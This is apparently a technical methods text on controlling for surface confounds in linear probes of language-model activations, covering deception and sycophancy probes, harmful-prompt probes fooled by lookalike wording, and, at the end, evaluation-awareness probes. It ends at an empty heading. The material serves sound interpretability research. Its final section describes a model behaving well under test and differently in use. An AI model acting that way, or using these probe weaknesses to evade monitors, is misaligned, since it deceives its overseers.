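The two classes in a contrast often come from different datasets, because few datasets contain both. To compare reasoning with recall, for example, an analyst might take maths problems from one benchmark and trivia questions from another. The maths problems will be longer, contain more numbers and use different words and layout. Each activation depends on all the text before it, so any of these differences can affect the activation that a probe reads. Length also shifts mean-pooled activations directly, because the first token makes up a smaller share of the mean in a longer prompt.

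Other fields have the same problem. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of brain scans in which the scans without tumours came from a different source than those with tumours. A classifier that saw only the files' header information, and no anatomy, detected tumours with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing gives 0.5.)

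### Measuring surface differences before probing

An analyst can look for such differences before running the model by training classifiers on the texts alone. A length-only classifier uses the number of tokens. A bag-of-words classifier uses word counts but not word order, usually with TF-IDF weights, which reduce the influence of words found in many texts. A metadata classifier uses each text's origin, such as its dataset, topic or template.

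If a length-only baseline scores at chance, that rules out length as the reason random directions succeed. A good score makes length a possible reason, not a confirmed one. The same is true of the norm-only and position-only baselines.

Each baseline should be trained on the same labels and tested on the same texts as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 training labels but 0.836 with 500. The choice of test set can matter even more. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, a header-only classifier for chest X-rays scored 0.992 on held-out files from the training pool and 0.496 on the official test set.

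Bag-of-words software often discards punctuation, capital letters and line breaks by default, so it can miss differences in layout. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore adds features such as the number of digits, commas and capitalised words. The paper counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that the probe beats the strongest text baseline.

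In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt (the developer's instructions) that conflicted with the user's request, for example by asking for a different output format, and trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. But some conflicts nearly always ended the same way, so a classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which one was in the system prompt reached 0.80. The best probe was 17 points above that baseline, while the difference-of-means direction, at 0.81, was barely above it.

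A probe can outperform word counts without detecting the intended concept, because activations also contain word order, layout and similarities between words. Probes have an advantage on sentiment, where word order matters for phrases like "not bad". In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a sentiment probe reached 0.97, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF.

A stronger test uses texts whose wording and meaning point to different labels. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that told harmful prompts from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy. Classifiers based on single words and word pairs scored between 84% and 100% on the same task. The researchers then replaced the harmful content and kept the grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased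 the harmless prompts to remove the typical phrasing, the probes recognised between 83% and 100% of them on the two datasets tested.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The training data contained few harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, so wording and harmfulness predicted the labels about equally well. The models may still represent harmfulness even though these probes did not learn it.

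Some probes outperform text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict what capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text baselines. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe did significantly better on new datasets than a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations.

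### Matching

The most direct way to control for length is to choose texts with the same length distribution in both classes. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi matched lengths this way to compare reasoning with factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024-dimensional activations. The reasoning prompts initially came from a set of competition maths problems and the recall prompts from a set of trivia questions, and token count alone classified them with 96.5% accuracy.

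Nabi first tried pairing each maths problem with a trivia question of nearly the same length, which left only 20 examples. Nabi then added a second dataset to each class, giving a pool of 160,624 prompts, or 97,477 without duplicates. Nabi applied the same template to every prompt, counted tokens with the model's tokenizer, sorted the prompts into bins ten tokens wide and matched the classes bin by bin. The final set had 200 prompts per class.

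| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only, before matching | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| Length only, after matching | 0.648 | 0.665 |
| TF-IDF, after matching | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Difference-of-means direction, after matching | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Length still has some predictive value after matching, probably because the bins are too wide. If every bin contains equally many prompts of each class, length ranks pairs from different bins no better than chance and can only separate prompts within the same bin. With k equally full bins, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + 1/(2k), so a value of 0.665 is possible only if most of the prompts fall into about three bins. Narrower bins would lower this value but require more data. A length difference this small can't explain a perfect AUROC, so length is not the main reason the direction works.

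Vocabulary could explain the direction's score. TF-IDF misclassified about 16 of the 400 prompts and the direction misclassified one, so the evidence that activations add anything to word counts rests on about 15 prompts. The direction's AUROC was already about 0.992 in the early layers, almost the same as TF-IDF's. The reasoning prompts were still all maths problems and the recall prompts all trivia. Nabi acknowledges this and claims only that a single direction separates these two groups of tasks. Matching the prompts on TF-IDF scores as well would help, but it would probably leave very little data because few maths problems look like trivia questions.

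Nabi also trained a probe on shuffled labels, and it had an AUROC of 0.48. This checks for errors in the analysis, such as test examples leaking into the training set. It doesn't rule out a difference in format, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with format as well as with the concept.

Matching can also make scores too high. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men's brains are larger on average, so the team selected a subset in which brain size and gender were uncorrelated. Accuracy should have dropped but didn't. Simulations showed that the selection tended to discard the people who were hardest to classify, leaving a sample that was unusually easy to classify.

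The texts left after length matching are unusual because they are the shortest maths problems and the longest trivia questions. Random directions' scores on these texts should be inflated in some of the same ways as the probe's, so they are a fairer comparison than the probe's score before matching.

### Padding

Padding keeps all the texts and adds filler to the shorter ones. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used padding to check a proposed sign of deception in language models. To make a model lie on questions it could answer correctly, Nyoma told it to play a fiction game in which a wrong answer was true. The honest prompts were short, direct questions, so length was an obvious alternative explanation for the sign.

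Nyoma didn't use a direction for this test. The measurement was "residual rank", which describes how varied the activations within one prompt are. At each layer, one stacks the activations of all tokens into a table with one row per token and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, in decreasing order. These measure how much of the table lies along each of its main directions. The residual rank is

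1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

It is near 0 if eight directions capture almost everything and higher if the activations spread over many more. Nyoma averaged it over layers.

For 20 geographical facts, Nyoma repeated the word "Note:" before the honest prompts until they had as many tokens as the lying ones. The honest prompts' average residual rank rose from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lying prompts. For all 20 facts, the lying prompt had the higher value before and after padding, and the AUROC remained at 1.0.

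Padding closed only about a quarter of the gap, so token count alone doesn't explain the separation. However, the filler may have been too weak a control. Copies of the same word have similar activations, so eight directions can capture most of them, whereas the lying prompts' extra tokens formed varied sentences. Neutral sentences of the same length might have raised the honest prompts' rank further.

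Another experiment in *Rift* controls for prompt length better. Nyoma asked models either to bluff an opponent or to help a teammate, in prompts of nearly the same length, and the models invented their own lies. Residual rank was higher for the lie on all 24 facts with one model and all 11 with another. The prompts still differ in content, so the higher rank could come from the instruction instead of the lie.

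Padding only one class can make a linear probe's score less reliable, because the filler itself distinguishes the classes. Nyoma padded honest prompts from an average of 43 tokens to 73 and found that a probe trained on English lies still had an AUROC of 1.0 in four other languages. But after padding, every honest prompt contained a string of "Note:" and every lying prompt contained role-play instructions, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting either one.

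Padding had a large effect on Phi-3, another small model. Nyoma converted activations into a form that is comparable across models and applied a probe trained on a Qwen model to Phi-3. The AUROC was 0.96 without padding and near 0 with it, which means that with padding the probe ranked almost all pairs of honest and lying texts in the wrong order. With padding, the distance between honest and lying texts in the converted activations was 0.35 for Phi-3 and about 0.10 for the other models. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the padding and treats the result as unresolved.

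Padding both classes to a common length doesn't fully remove the effect of length, because the class with shorter texts still gets more filler. An analyst can test for this by padding a random half of the honest texts and checking whether random directions separate them from the other half. If the directions do, the filler is affecting the scores.

### Regressing out

The third control leaves the texts unchanged and removes the effect of length or format from the activations. The analyst fits a regression that predicts each of the d entries of an activation from the surface features, subtracts the predictions and probes what remains.

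*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined the claim that models represent different types of reasoning separately. It used 250 questions each from LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a probe on the last prompt token identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

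Sahoo and colleagues then regressed out the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format accounted for the entire separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each reasoning type came from exactly one dataset, so removing the source also removes the label, whatever the model represents. Suppose one entry of the activation is 3 and 5 for two deductive questions, and 9 and 11 for two inductive ones. A regression on source predicts each dataset's average, 4 and 10. Subtracting these predictions leaves −1 and 1 in both classes. The subtraction would remove the original gap of 6 whether it came from reasoning type, vocabulary or layout.

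*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that in any number of dimensions, if all classes have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. This holds for any convex loss, including the one logistic regression minimises. Regressing out the source with ordinary least squares makes the class means exactly equal. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the predictions slightly and can leave a small difference between the means, but their near-chance result indicates that little difference remained.

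(The proof doesn't cover AUROC, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. If one class has the scores 0, 0 and 0 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both average 0, but the second class scores higher in six of the nine pairs.)

Since removing the source is enough to equalise the class means, the drop to chance also doesn't show whether the probe used the number of options or the response length. Sahoo and colleagues tested the number of options in two other ways. A probe on only the two datasets with four options was still nearly perfect, so it didn't need that cue. A classifier that saw only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is puzzling because only αNLI has two options. The classifier could have reached 66.7% by recognising all the αNLI questions and guessing between the other two datasets.

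Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may have removed real signal, and they leave a regression without the source variable to future work. They also warn, rightly, that high accuracy on these questions is no evidence that the model represents reasoning types, because a probe trained to predict the source also scored 100%. The experiment can't show that the model doesn't represent reasoning types either. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) makes the same argument about a dataset in which each of 16 gene labels came from a single study, so a classifier that had learned the biology would have made the same correct predictions and the same errors as one that recognised the studies.

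Some of the evidence in Sahoo and colleagues' paper doesn't depend on the regression. They compared the model's written reasoning on 750 questions with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, about five standard errors above chance. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks, but the above-chance result shows that the written reasoning differs somewhat, which could again be due to subject matter.

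Regressing out a surface feature is more informative when the feature varies within each class. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a probe for claims with dubious research methods, which were shorter on average than the plausible claims. A length-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.81. The probe's AUROC on new subject areas was 0.92, and it fell to 0.79 when the direction that best tracked length was removed. Length evidently contributed to the score but didn't account for all of it.

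Regressing length out of activations can remove too much or too little. Suppose the concept adds a vector t to the activation and each extra token adds g. If the texts with the concept are longer, a regression on length alone estimates g plus some multiple of t, because it attributes part of the concept's effect to length. Removing that direction weakens the probe unfairly. A straight-line regression also misses curved effects, such as the first token's contribution to a mean-pooled activation, which is proportional to 1/n for a text of n tokens.

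The analyst can avoid the first error by estimating the length effect within each class, where the concept doesn't vary. This requires enough variation in length within each class. Sahoo and colleagues couldn't have estimated the effect of source this way, because every question in a class had the same source.

Regression can also push accuracy below chance. Snoek and colleagues found this when they regressed out brain size on their whole dataset before splitting it into training and test parts. In the extreme case, the regression makes the class means equal over all the data. If one class then has a slightly higher mean in the training part, it must have a slightly lower mean in the test part, so a classifier learns a rule that fails on the test part. Fitting the regression on the training part alone and applying it unchanged to the test part removed this bias.

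### Separating the label from the source

All three controls are meant to correct for data in which the concept and the format vary together. It is better to collect data in which they don't, for example by using the same text under both labels. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts and cut off the last five words of each. They presented each unfinished fact as the model's own reply, once after a system prompt describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive.

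The probe used only the activations of the unfinished fact. These words are identical under both labels, so their length, vocabulary and layout can't separate the classes. In the pair the paper prints, the two full prompts also have the same number of tokens. But attention carries information forward from the system prompt, so the activations can still differ because one prompt contained the word "deceptive". The design therefore can't distinguish an intention to deceive from information carried over from the instruction.

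*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt. The model first answered each multiple-choice question ten times, and only questions that got the same answer every time were kept. A hint then pushed the model towards a different answer. Sampling up to 16 replies per prompt produced both an honest and a deceptive reply for 197 to 601 questions per model. The replies can still differ in length and wording, but the probe reads a fixed follow-up question, such as whether the model would have given the same answer without outside help.

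Matching texts closely doesn't help if the label always coincides with something else the probe could learn. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B in a game where it should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Paired prompts differed only in the word "ally" or "rival". A probe trained on ally prompts to read the true bit had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, and the probe had apparently learned the answer, which is reversed for rivals. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth.

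A probe trained on both kinds of prompts scored 1.000 on the same rival activations. It also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. The result still shows that the activations contained information about the true bit.

The same approach works for format, by including every format in both classes. Suppose deception adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, a change of format adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, and all other within-class variance totals 100. If all deceptive texts have one format and all honest texts the other, the squared distance between the class means is 101. The separation ratio is then 1.01, and a typical random direction has an AUROC of 0.76.

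If each class is split evenly between the two formats, format no longer contributes to the difference between the class means. The squared distance between the means falls to 1, and the variation in format within each class raises the variance to 125. The ratio of squared distance to variance is then 0.008, and a typical random direction has an AUROC of about 0.53. The difference-of-means direction, which had pointed almost entirely along format, now points along deception alone.

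*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses training data of this kind, with benchmark-style and casual prompts in both classes. Bajwa and Poesio take a similar approach in their data on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that detects only agreement misclassifies them.

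With such data, an analyst can also score a probe and random directions separately within each source, so that differences between sources can't raise either score. For reasoning types, Sahoo and colleagues suggest comparing question types within a single benchmark, such as the subtypes in LogiQA.

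## How to build a random-direction baseline

Controls for norm, position, length and format each test one suspected difference between the classes. A random-direction baseline can be run without guessing the difference. It measures how well directions built without the concept separate the same texts, which is the score a probe has to beat.

### The procedure

1. Fix the texts, the layers, the token position or pooling rule, and the scoring rule before computing any scores.
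2. Score the real direction, for example by its highest folded AUROC over all layers.
3. Draw N content-free directions, each with one vector per layer.
4. Score every draw exactly as in step 2, with the same freedom to flip signs and choose layers.
5. Let k be the number of draws that score at least as high as the real direction, and compute p = (k + 1)/(N + 1).
6. Report the whole distribution of the draws' scores, together with p and the standardised excess, which is the real score minus the draws' average, divided by their standard deviation.

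Suppose a probe scores 0.85 at its best layer. If 1,000 draws average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 11 of them reach 0.85, then p is 12/1,001, or 0.012, and the standardised excess is 2.5.

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. An analyst who fixed the probe's sign in advance shouldn't fold any scores. Leaving them unfolded roughly halves p, because only about half of the draws that score high after folding have the right sign. An analyst who chose the layer on training texts should use that layer for every draw. If the probe's score is its best across three prompt templates, each draw's score should also be its best across those three.

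The standardised excess matters because two baselines with the same average can have very different spreads. It can't replace p, because best-layer scores don't follow a Gaussian distribution. They also can't exceed 1, so even a perfect probe can score only 0.05 above a baseline that averages 0.95.

### How many draws

If the real direction were just another draw, its score would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. The probability p that at most k of the N random draws match or beat it is then (k + 1)/(N + 1). With ten draws, p can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the real direction beats them all. With 20 draws, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048.

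Testing each layer separately requires many more draws. The last column of this table applies the Holm correction for 21 layers, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21.

| Draws | Smallest possible p | Smallest possible p after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used 100 shuffled-label probes, which is too few for its corrected tests, and it rightly calls that comparison uninformative. Scoring each draw at its own best layer avoids the problem because it leaves only one test, which needs no correction.

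Many analysts compute k/N instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this makes false positives more common. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a direction would pass if at most one draw beat it, which happens by luck 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. In genomics, Phipson and Smyth's field, an analyst who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each will get a p-value of zero for about 30 genes even if none has any effect.

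*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact if all draws differ from one another and from the real arrangement. Gaussian directions always differ, but shuffled labels can repeat when there are few texts, which makes the formula slightly too cautious. Very small datasets also limit how small p can get. Five pairs of texts allow 32 patterns of plus and minus signs, but reversing every sign gives the same folded score, so there are only 16 distinct results and p can't fall below 1/16.

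*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares a probe's AUROC of 0.814 with ten random directions, which scored 0.476 ± 0.102. If 0.102 is their standard deviation, the standardised excess is 3.3, but ten directions can't give a p-value below 0.09. The probe's score was also its highest at any layer, while the random directions were scored only at that layer.

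Ten random directions can be enough when a study pools many comparisons. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) removed a concept's direction from the activations and measured how much of the separation between the classes disappeared. Removing the concept direction eliminated more of the separation than removing any of ten random directions in all 472 combinations of model and concept. By chance, this would happen in only about 43 of them.

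Random directions are a weak comparison for tests that remove a direction from the activations. Removing the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random one reduced it by 0.07%. In d dimensions, a random direction contains only about 1/d of the squared gap between the class means, so removing it barely changes the separation. In a probe's score, by contrast, d cancels. Henry notes that the random result is at the 1/d level and doesn't treat the ratio of the two percentages as an effect size.

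### Which directions to draw

A "null" is a rule for drawing content-free directions. Different nulls preserve different properties of the real direction, and the choice of null can affect whether a probe passes.

| Null | How to draw it | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Scale a Gaussian vector to length one | Only the length |
| Principal components | Mix the top few components with Gaussian weights | The directions in which activations vary most |
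| Shuffled labels | Reassign the training labels at random and refit | The training texts and the fitting method |
| Sign-flipped pairs | Reverse each pair's difference at random, then average | The pairing and the fitting method |
| Layer-correlated | Make each layer's vector resemble the previous layer's | How gradually the direction changes with depth |
| Matched categories | Form random groups with the same norm, length and frequency as the real classes | Surface differences between the classes |

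### Control tasks and shuffled labels

The use of random labels as a control for probes goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

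A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network could have memorised much of the task, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the standard check.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is relatively trivial and unlike natural language, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in the task but can be a noun or a verb in real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method reached 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations contain the identity of the word, so control accuracy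 partly reflects the activations and not only the probe's capacity to memorise.

Hewitt and Liang trained and tested on the same random tags, which works because words recur in the test set. Whole texts rarely recur, so a probe trained on shuffled text labels will score near chance on held-out shuffled labels, whatever the activations contain. To get a baseline, an analyst has to fit a direction to shuffled labels and score it against the real ones. Noël adapted control tasks this way because difference-of-means directions allow little memorisation.

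Shuffled-label directions need the same grouping as the real probe, with related examples kept together when the data is split. The training examples in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the members of a pair, accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, because many test examples closely resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed every token of a model's written reasoning and kept all tokens from the same question together, because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

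### Nulls that follow the activations

Fitted directions often lie where the activations vary most, but isotropic random directions don't favour those dimensions. Drawing the random directions from the span of the top principal components makes the comparison stricter, but these directions can encode the concept even though no labels were used to choose them.

In the earlier example, the noise has variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the class means are 4 apart, and a typical isotropic direction has an AUROC of 0.52. If the classes are of equal size, the gap adds 4 to the variance along the line between the means, so with enough texts that line becomes the first principal component. A random mixture of the top eight components has, on average, an eighth of its squared length along this line. At that average, the squared standardised gap is 16/8 = 2, which gives an AUROC of about 0.84.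 The baseline for the same texts is therefore 0.52 if the null uses isotropic directions and about 0.84 if it uses random mixtures of the top eight components.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much random directions from several nulls overlap with a real direction. They studied steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output, but the overlap depends only on how one draws the directions. Their real direction was a difference of means intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Its cosine with isotropic draws had a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.34 for draws from the top eight components. A direction lying entirely within those components would give 1/√8, or about 0.35, so those components contained almost all of the real direction.

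In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, random directions drawn from a Gaussian with the covariance of the training activations led to the same conclusion at the last layer as isotropic ones. Using the covariance of the test activations instead raised the corrected p-value for the main contrast to 0.19. The test activations differ between the test classes, so their covariance may have biased the random directions toward that difference.

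On that contrast, the probe scored above the middle 95% of shuffled-label probes at five of 21 layers, but above the middle 95% of isotropic directions at only two. These counts are uncorrected. Reporting only the shuffled-label comparison would have made the probe look much better.

### Flipping the signs of pairs

When the texts come in pairs, the difference-of-means direction is the average of the differences within pairs. Flipping the sign of each difference with probability one half before averaging gives a null direction that uses the same texts, pairing and fitting method. The random signs cancel on average, which shrinks the concept's component, but scaling the result to length one can restore much of it.

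If 100 pairs have differences that each contain a component of 4 along the concept and unrelated noise of length 3, the real average keeps the full 4 along the concept, while its noise shrinks to about 3/√100 = 0.3. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences typically shrinks the average's concept component to about 4/√100 = 0.4 and leaves its noise at about 0.3. The flipped average is short, but it still points largely along the concept, with a typical cosine of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Using more pairs wouldn't lower this cosine, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

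Luo and colleagues derived a general rule for the standard deviation of the cosine between the sign-flipped draws and the real direction. It is approximately the root-mean-square component of the pair differences along their average direction, divided by the root-mean-square length of the differences. For the paper's main direction, the rule predicted 0.61 and the measured value was 0.58. About a quarter of the sign-flipped draws had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. Across 21 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

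This overlap affected their result. The real direction changed the model's answers more than any of 320 isotropic draws or 320 draws from the top components, but four of 320 sign-flipped draws had a larger effect. That gives p = 5/321, or 0.016, which is above the 0.01 threshold they had fixed in advance. All four draws had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the real direction. The p-value is still valid if the two members of each pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, but failing this test doesn't mean the real direction is no better than an unrelated one. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no extra model runs.

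A later experiment used equal numbers of plus and minus signs within each block of 16 pairs. In the example with 100 pairs, equal numbers of each sign would cancel the concept component exactly. But the real arrangement has only plus signs, so it isn't one of the balanced patterns, and the rank argument behind p no longer holds exactly.

### Keeping the layers correlated

Neighbouring layers overlap, so choosing the best of 30 layers amounts to fewer than 30 independent tries. A random baseline whose vectors change faster with depth than the real direction does gets more independent tries, which raises its best-layer score.

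Drawing a new isotropic vector at every layer can make the baseline too high, because the best score rises with the number of independent tries. For a separation ratio of 0.5, the median best score is 0.74 if the layers amount to three independent tries, 0.82 for ten, and 0.87 for 30.

Noël tried to match the real directions with an autoregressive null, in which each layer's vector is a mixture of the previous one and fresh noise:

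u(next layer) = ρ u(this layer) + √(1 − ρ²) z

Here z is a new Gaussian vector and ρ sets the similarity between neighbouring layers. Noël used ρ = 0.89, the value measured for the real directions. Under this rule, the similarity falls to 0.89¹⁰, or about 0.31, after ten layers. The real directions stayed similar across more layers, so the random baseline still had more effectively independent tries. Noël's own directions scored below this baseline in six of seven models, but below the shuffled-label baseline in only three.

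Noël therefore treats the label-based null as the main one. It avoids the problem if the analyst shuffles the labels once per draw and uses the same shuffle at every layer, because the draw then preserves any correlation between the model's layers.

### Matching the null on surface features

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, built a null that, unlike those above, deliberately reproduces a difference in norm or length between the classes. They studied the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and converts the model's final activation into next-token scores. They used probes to test whether the rows separated 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, at different stages of training.

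Categories can differ in word frequency or row norm, so He and colleagues replaced each category's tokens with random tokens from the same bins of frequency, length, row norm and several other features. They then trained new probes on these random categories. In a second control, they shuffled the category labels within the bins, and in a third they gave a probe only the surface features. In Pythia-160M, 33 of the 35 real categories scored above the 95th percentile of both random controls by training step 512, and all 35 did by step 1,000.

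Each control used only 20 random sets per category. A real category with no advantage would beat all 20 about once in 21 times, so luck would produce one or two such categories out of 35 and can't plausibly explain the 33 observed.

The matched controls didn't account for word overlap between the training and test sets. For 37% of the category tokens in the test set, another form of the same word, such as "Dog" for "dog", was in the training set. Keeping all forms of a word in the same set lowered the final median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841. One category, with 24 tokens from only 14 words, fell to chance throughout training.

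The same idea could work for deception probes. An analyst with enough honest texts could split them into two groups whose lengths and norms match those of the honest and deceptive classes, then fit and test a direction on these groups. If that direction separated the groups as well as the real probe separates the real classes, length and norm could explain the probe's score.

### A small baseline in practice

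In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Florian Braun (2026) used random directions in a study of politeness and other social conventions in Japanese with TinySwallow-1.5B. Braun tested four features, each with 56 pairs of scenarios, and read the activations at two positions: the end of the prompt and after a suitable or unsuitable continuation. Across these eight combinations of feature and position, random directions had balanced accuracies between 0.518 and 0.647.

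A trained probe for honorifics scored 0.959 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.641 for a random direction. For implied subjects and for references to one's own group or another group, the trained probes scored 0.476 and 0.376, below the random directions' 0.518 and 0.541. Braun reasonably counts only the honorifics probe as a clear success. But each comparison used only one random vector, so the p-value could not have been below 1/2, and we can't tell whether 0.641 is typical of random directions.

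The fourth probe, for indirect refusals, scored 0.953, far above the random direction's 0.571. Braun then tested whether the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario. It did for 93% of the honorifics items but only 43% of the refusal items. The comparison with a random direction had not revealed a problem, but Braun concluded that the refusal score was an artefact of the dataset, whose prompts still differed in surface content.

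### What a high or low baseline means

A low random-direction baseline doesn't show that a trained probe detects the intended concept, because the probe can pick up a difference much too narrow for random directions to detect. In the example with 4,096 noisy dimensions, the difference-of-means direction would separate the classes just as well if the gap between them came from punctuation instead of deception.

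If a probe doesn't beat the random directions, its score gives no reason to prefer its direction over theirs. The activations may still contain the concept, though, because a dominant concept also raises the random baseline.

Fitting a direction on the test classes themselves, with cross-validation, shows how well a single direction can separate them. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, such directions reached at least 0.96 on the main contrast at every layer. They also reached 1.00 on a control that compared only two versions of the source text, so nearly perfect separation on these data didn't require the concept.

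Repeating the measurement on new texts doesn't replace the baseline. In the same study, the probe's AUROC at a given layer had a standard deviation of at most 0.025 across five regenerations of all the test texts, but a random direction's score would also be stable.

Beating isotropic random directions doesn't show that a direction is the real one, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the real direction. In Luo and colleagues' steering experiments, random draws with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real direction had 73% of its effect on average, so many different directions could have passed the isotropic test.

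| Random directions | Real direction | What an analyst may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Also near chance | Nothing connects this direction with the classes, but another direction may separate them |
| Near chance | Far above them | The direction separates the classes unusually well, because of the concept or a surface difference |
| High | Within their range | The score doesn't support this direction in particular, but the concept may still be present |
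| High | Far above them | The direction is better than arbitrary ones, but its full score overstates the evidence for it |
| High, but near chance after matching surface features | Any score | A surface difference probably caused the high baseline |
| High even after matching surface features | Any score | A dominant concept is more likely, though unmatched differences may remain |
| Isotropic draws low, sign-flipped draws high | Between the two | The direction beats unrelated ones, and the sign-flipped draws may contain the concept |

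## Evaluation-awareness probes under these controls

A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and several groups have looked for it with difference-of-means directions. Two studies using the same test prompts disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and neither compared its scores with those of random directions.

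### The contrast prompts and the test set

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They used 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options (A) Yes and (B) No. They gave each question to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activation at the answer. At each layer, they computed the difference-of-means direction between answers that indicate a test and those that indicate ordinary use. Each letter is the "test" answer about half the time, so the effect of the letter should roughly cancel.

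The test set was 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, scored with mean pooling. Half are real user requests labeled "deployment", such as one for a lecture about the critical path method. The other half are synthetic multiple-choice questions labeled "testing". The classes therefore differ in layout and vocabulary as well as in whether they come from a test.

The direction's best AUROC was 0.816, at layer 23 of 80. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and random directions 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness instead of spurious correlations.

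The random baseline is too lenient to support this, because they picked the probe's layer on the test set but scored the random directions only at that layer. A more informative comparison is the direction they built from simple factual statements, such as "Cells are the complex units of life", each followed by a question about whether the statement is true. It scored 0.795, also at layer 23, which is almost as high as the direction built from questions about being tested. True-or-false questions resemble a quiz, but these never mention evaluation.

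### Opposite trends with model size

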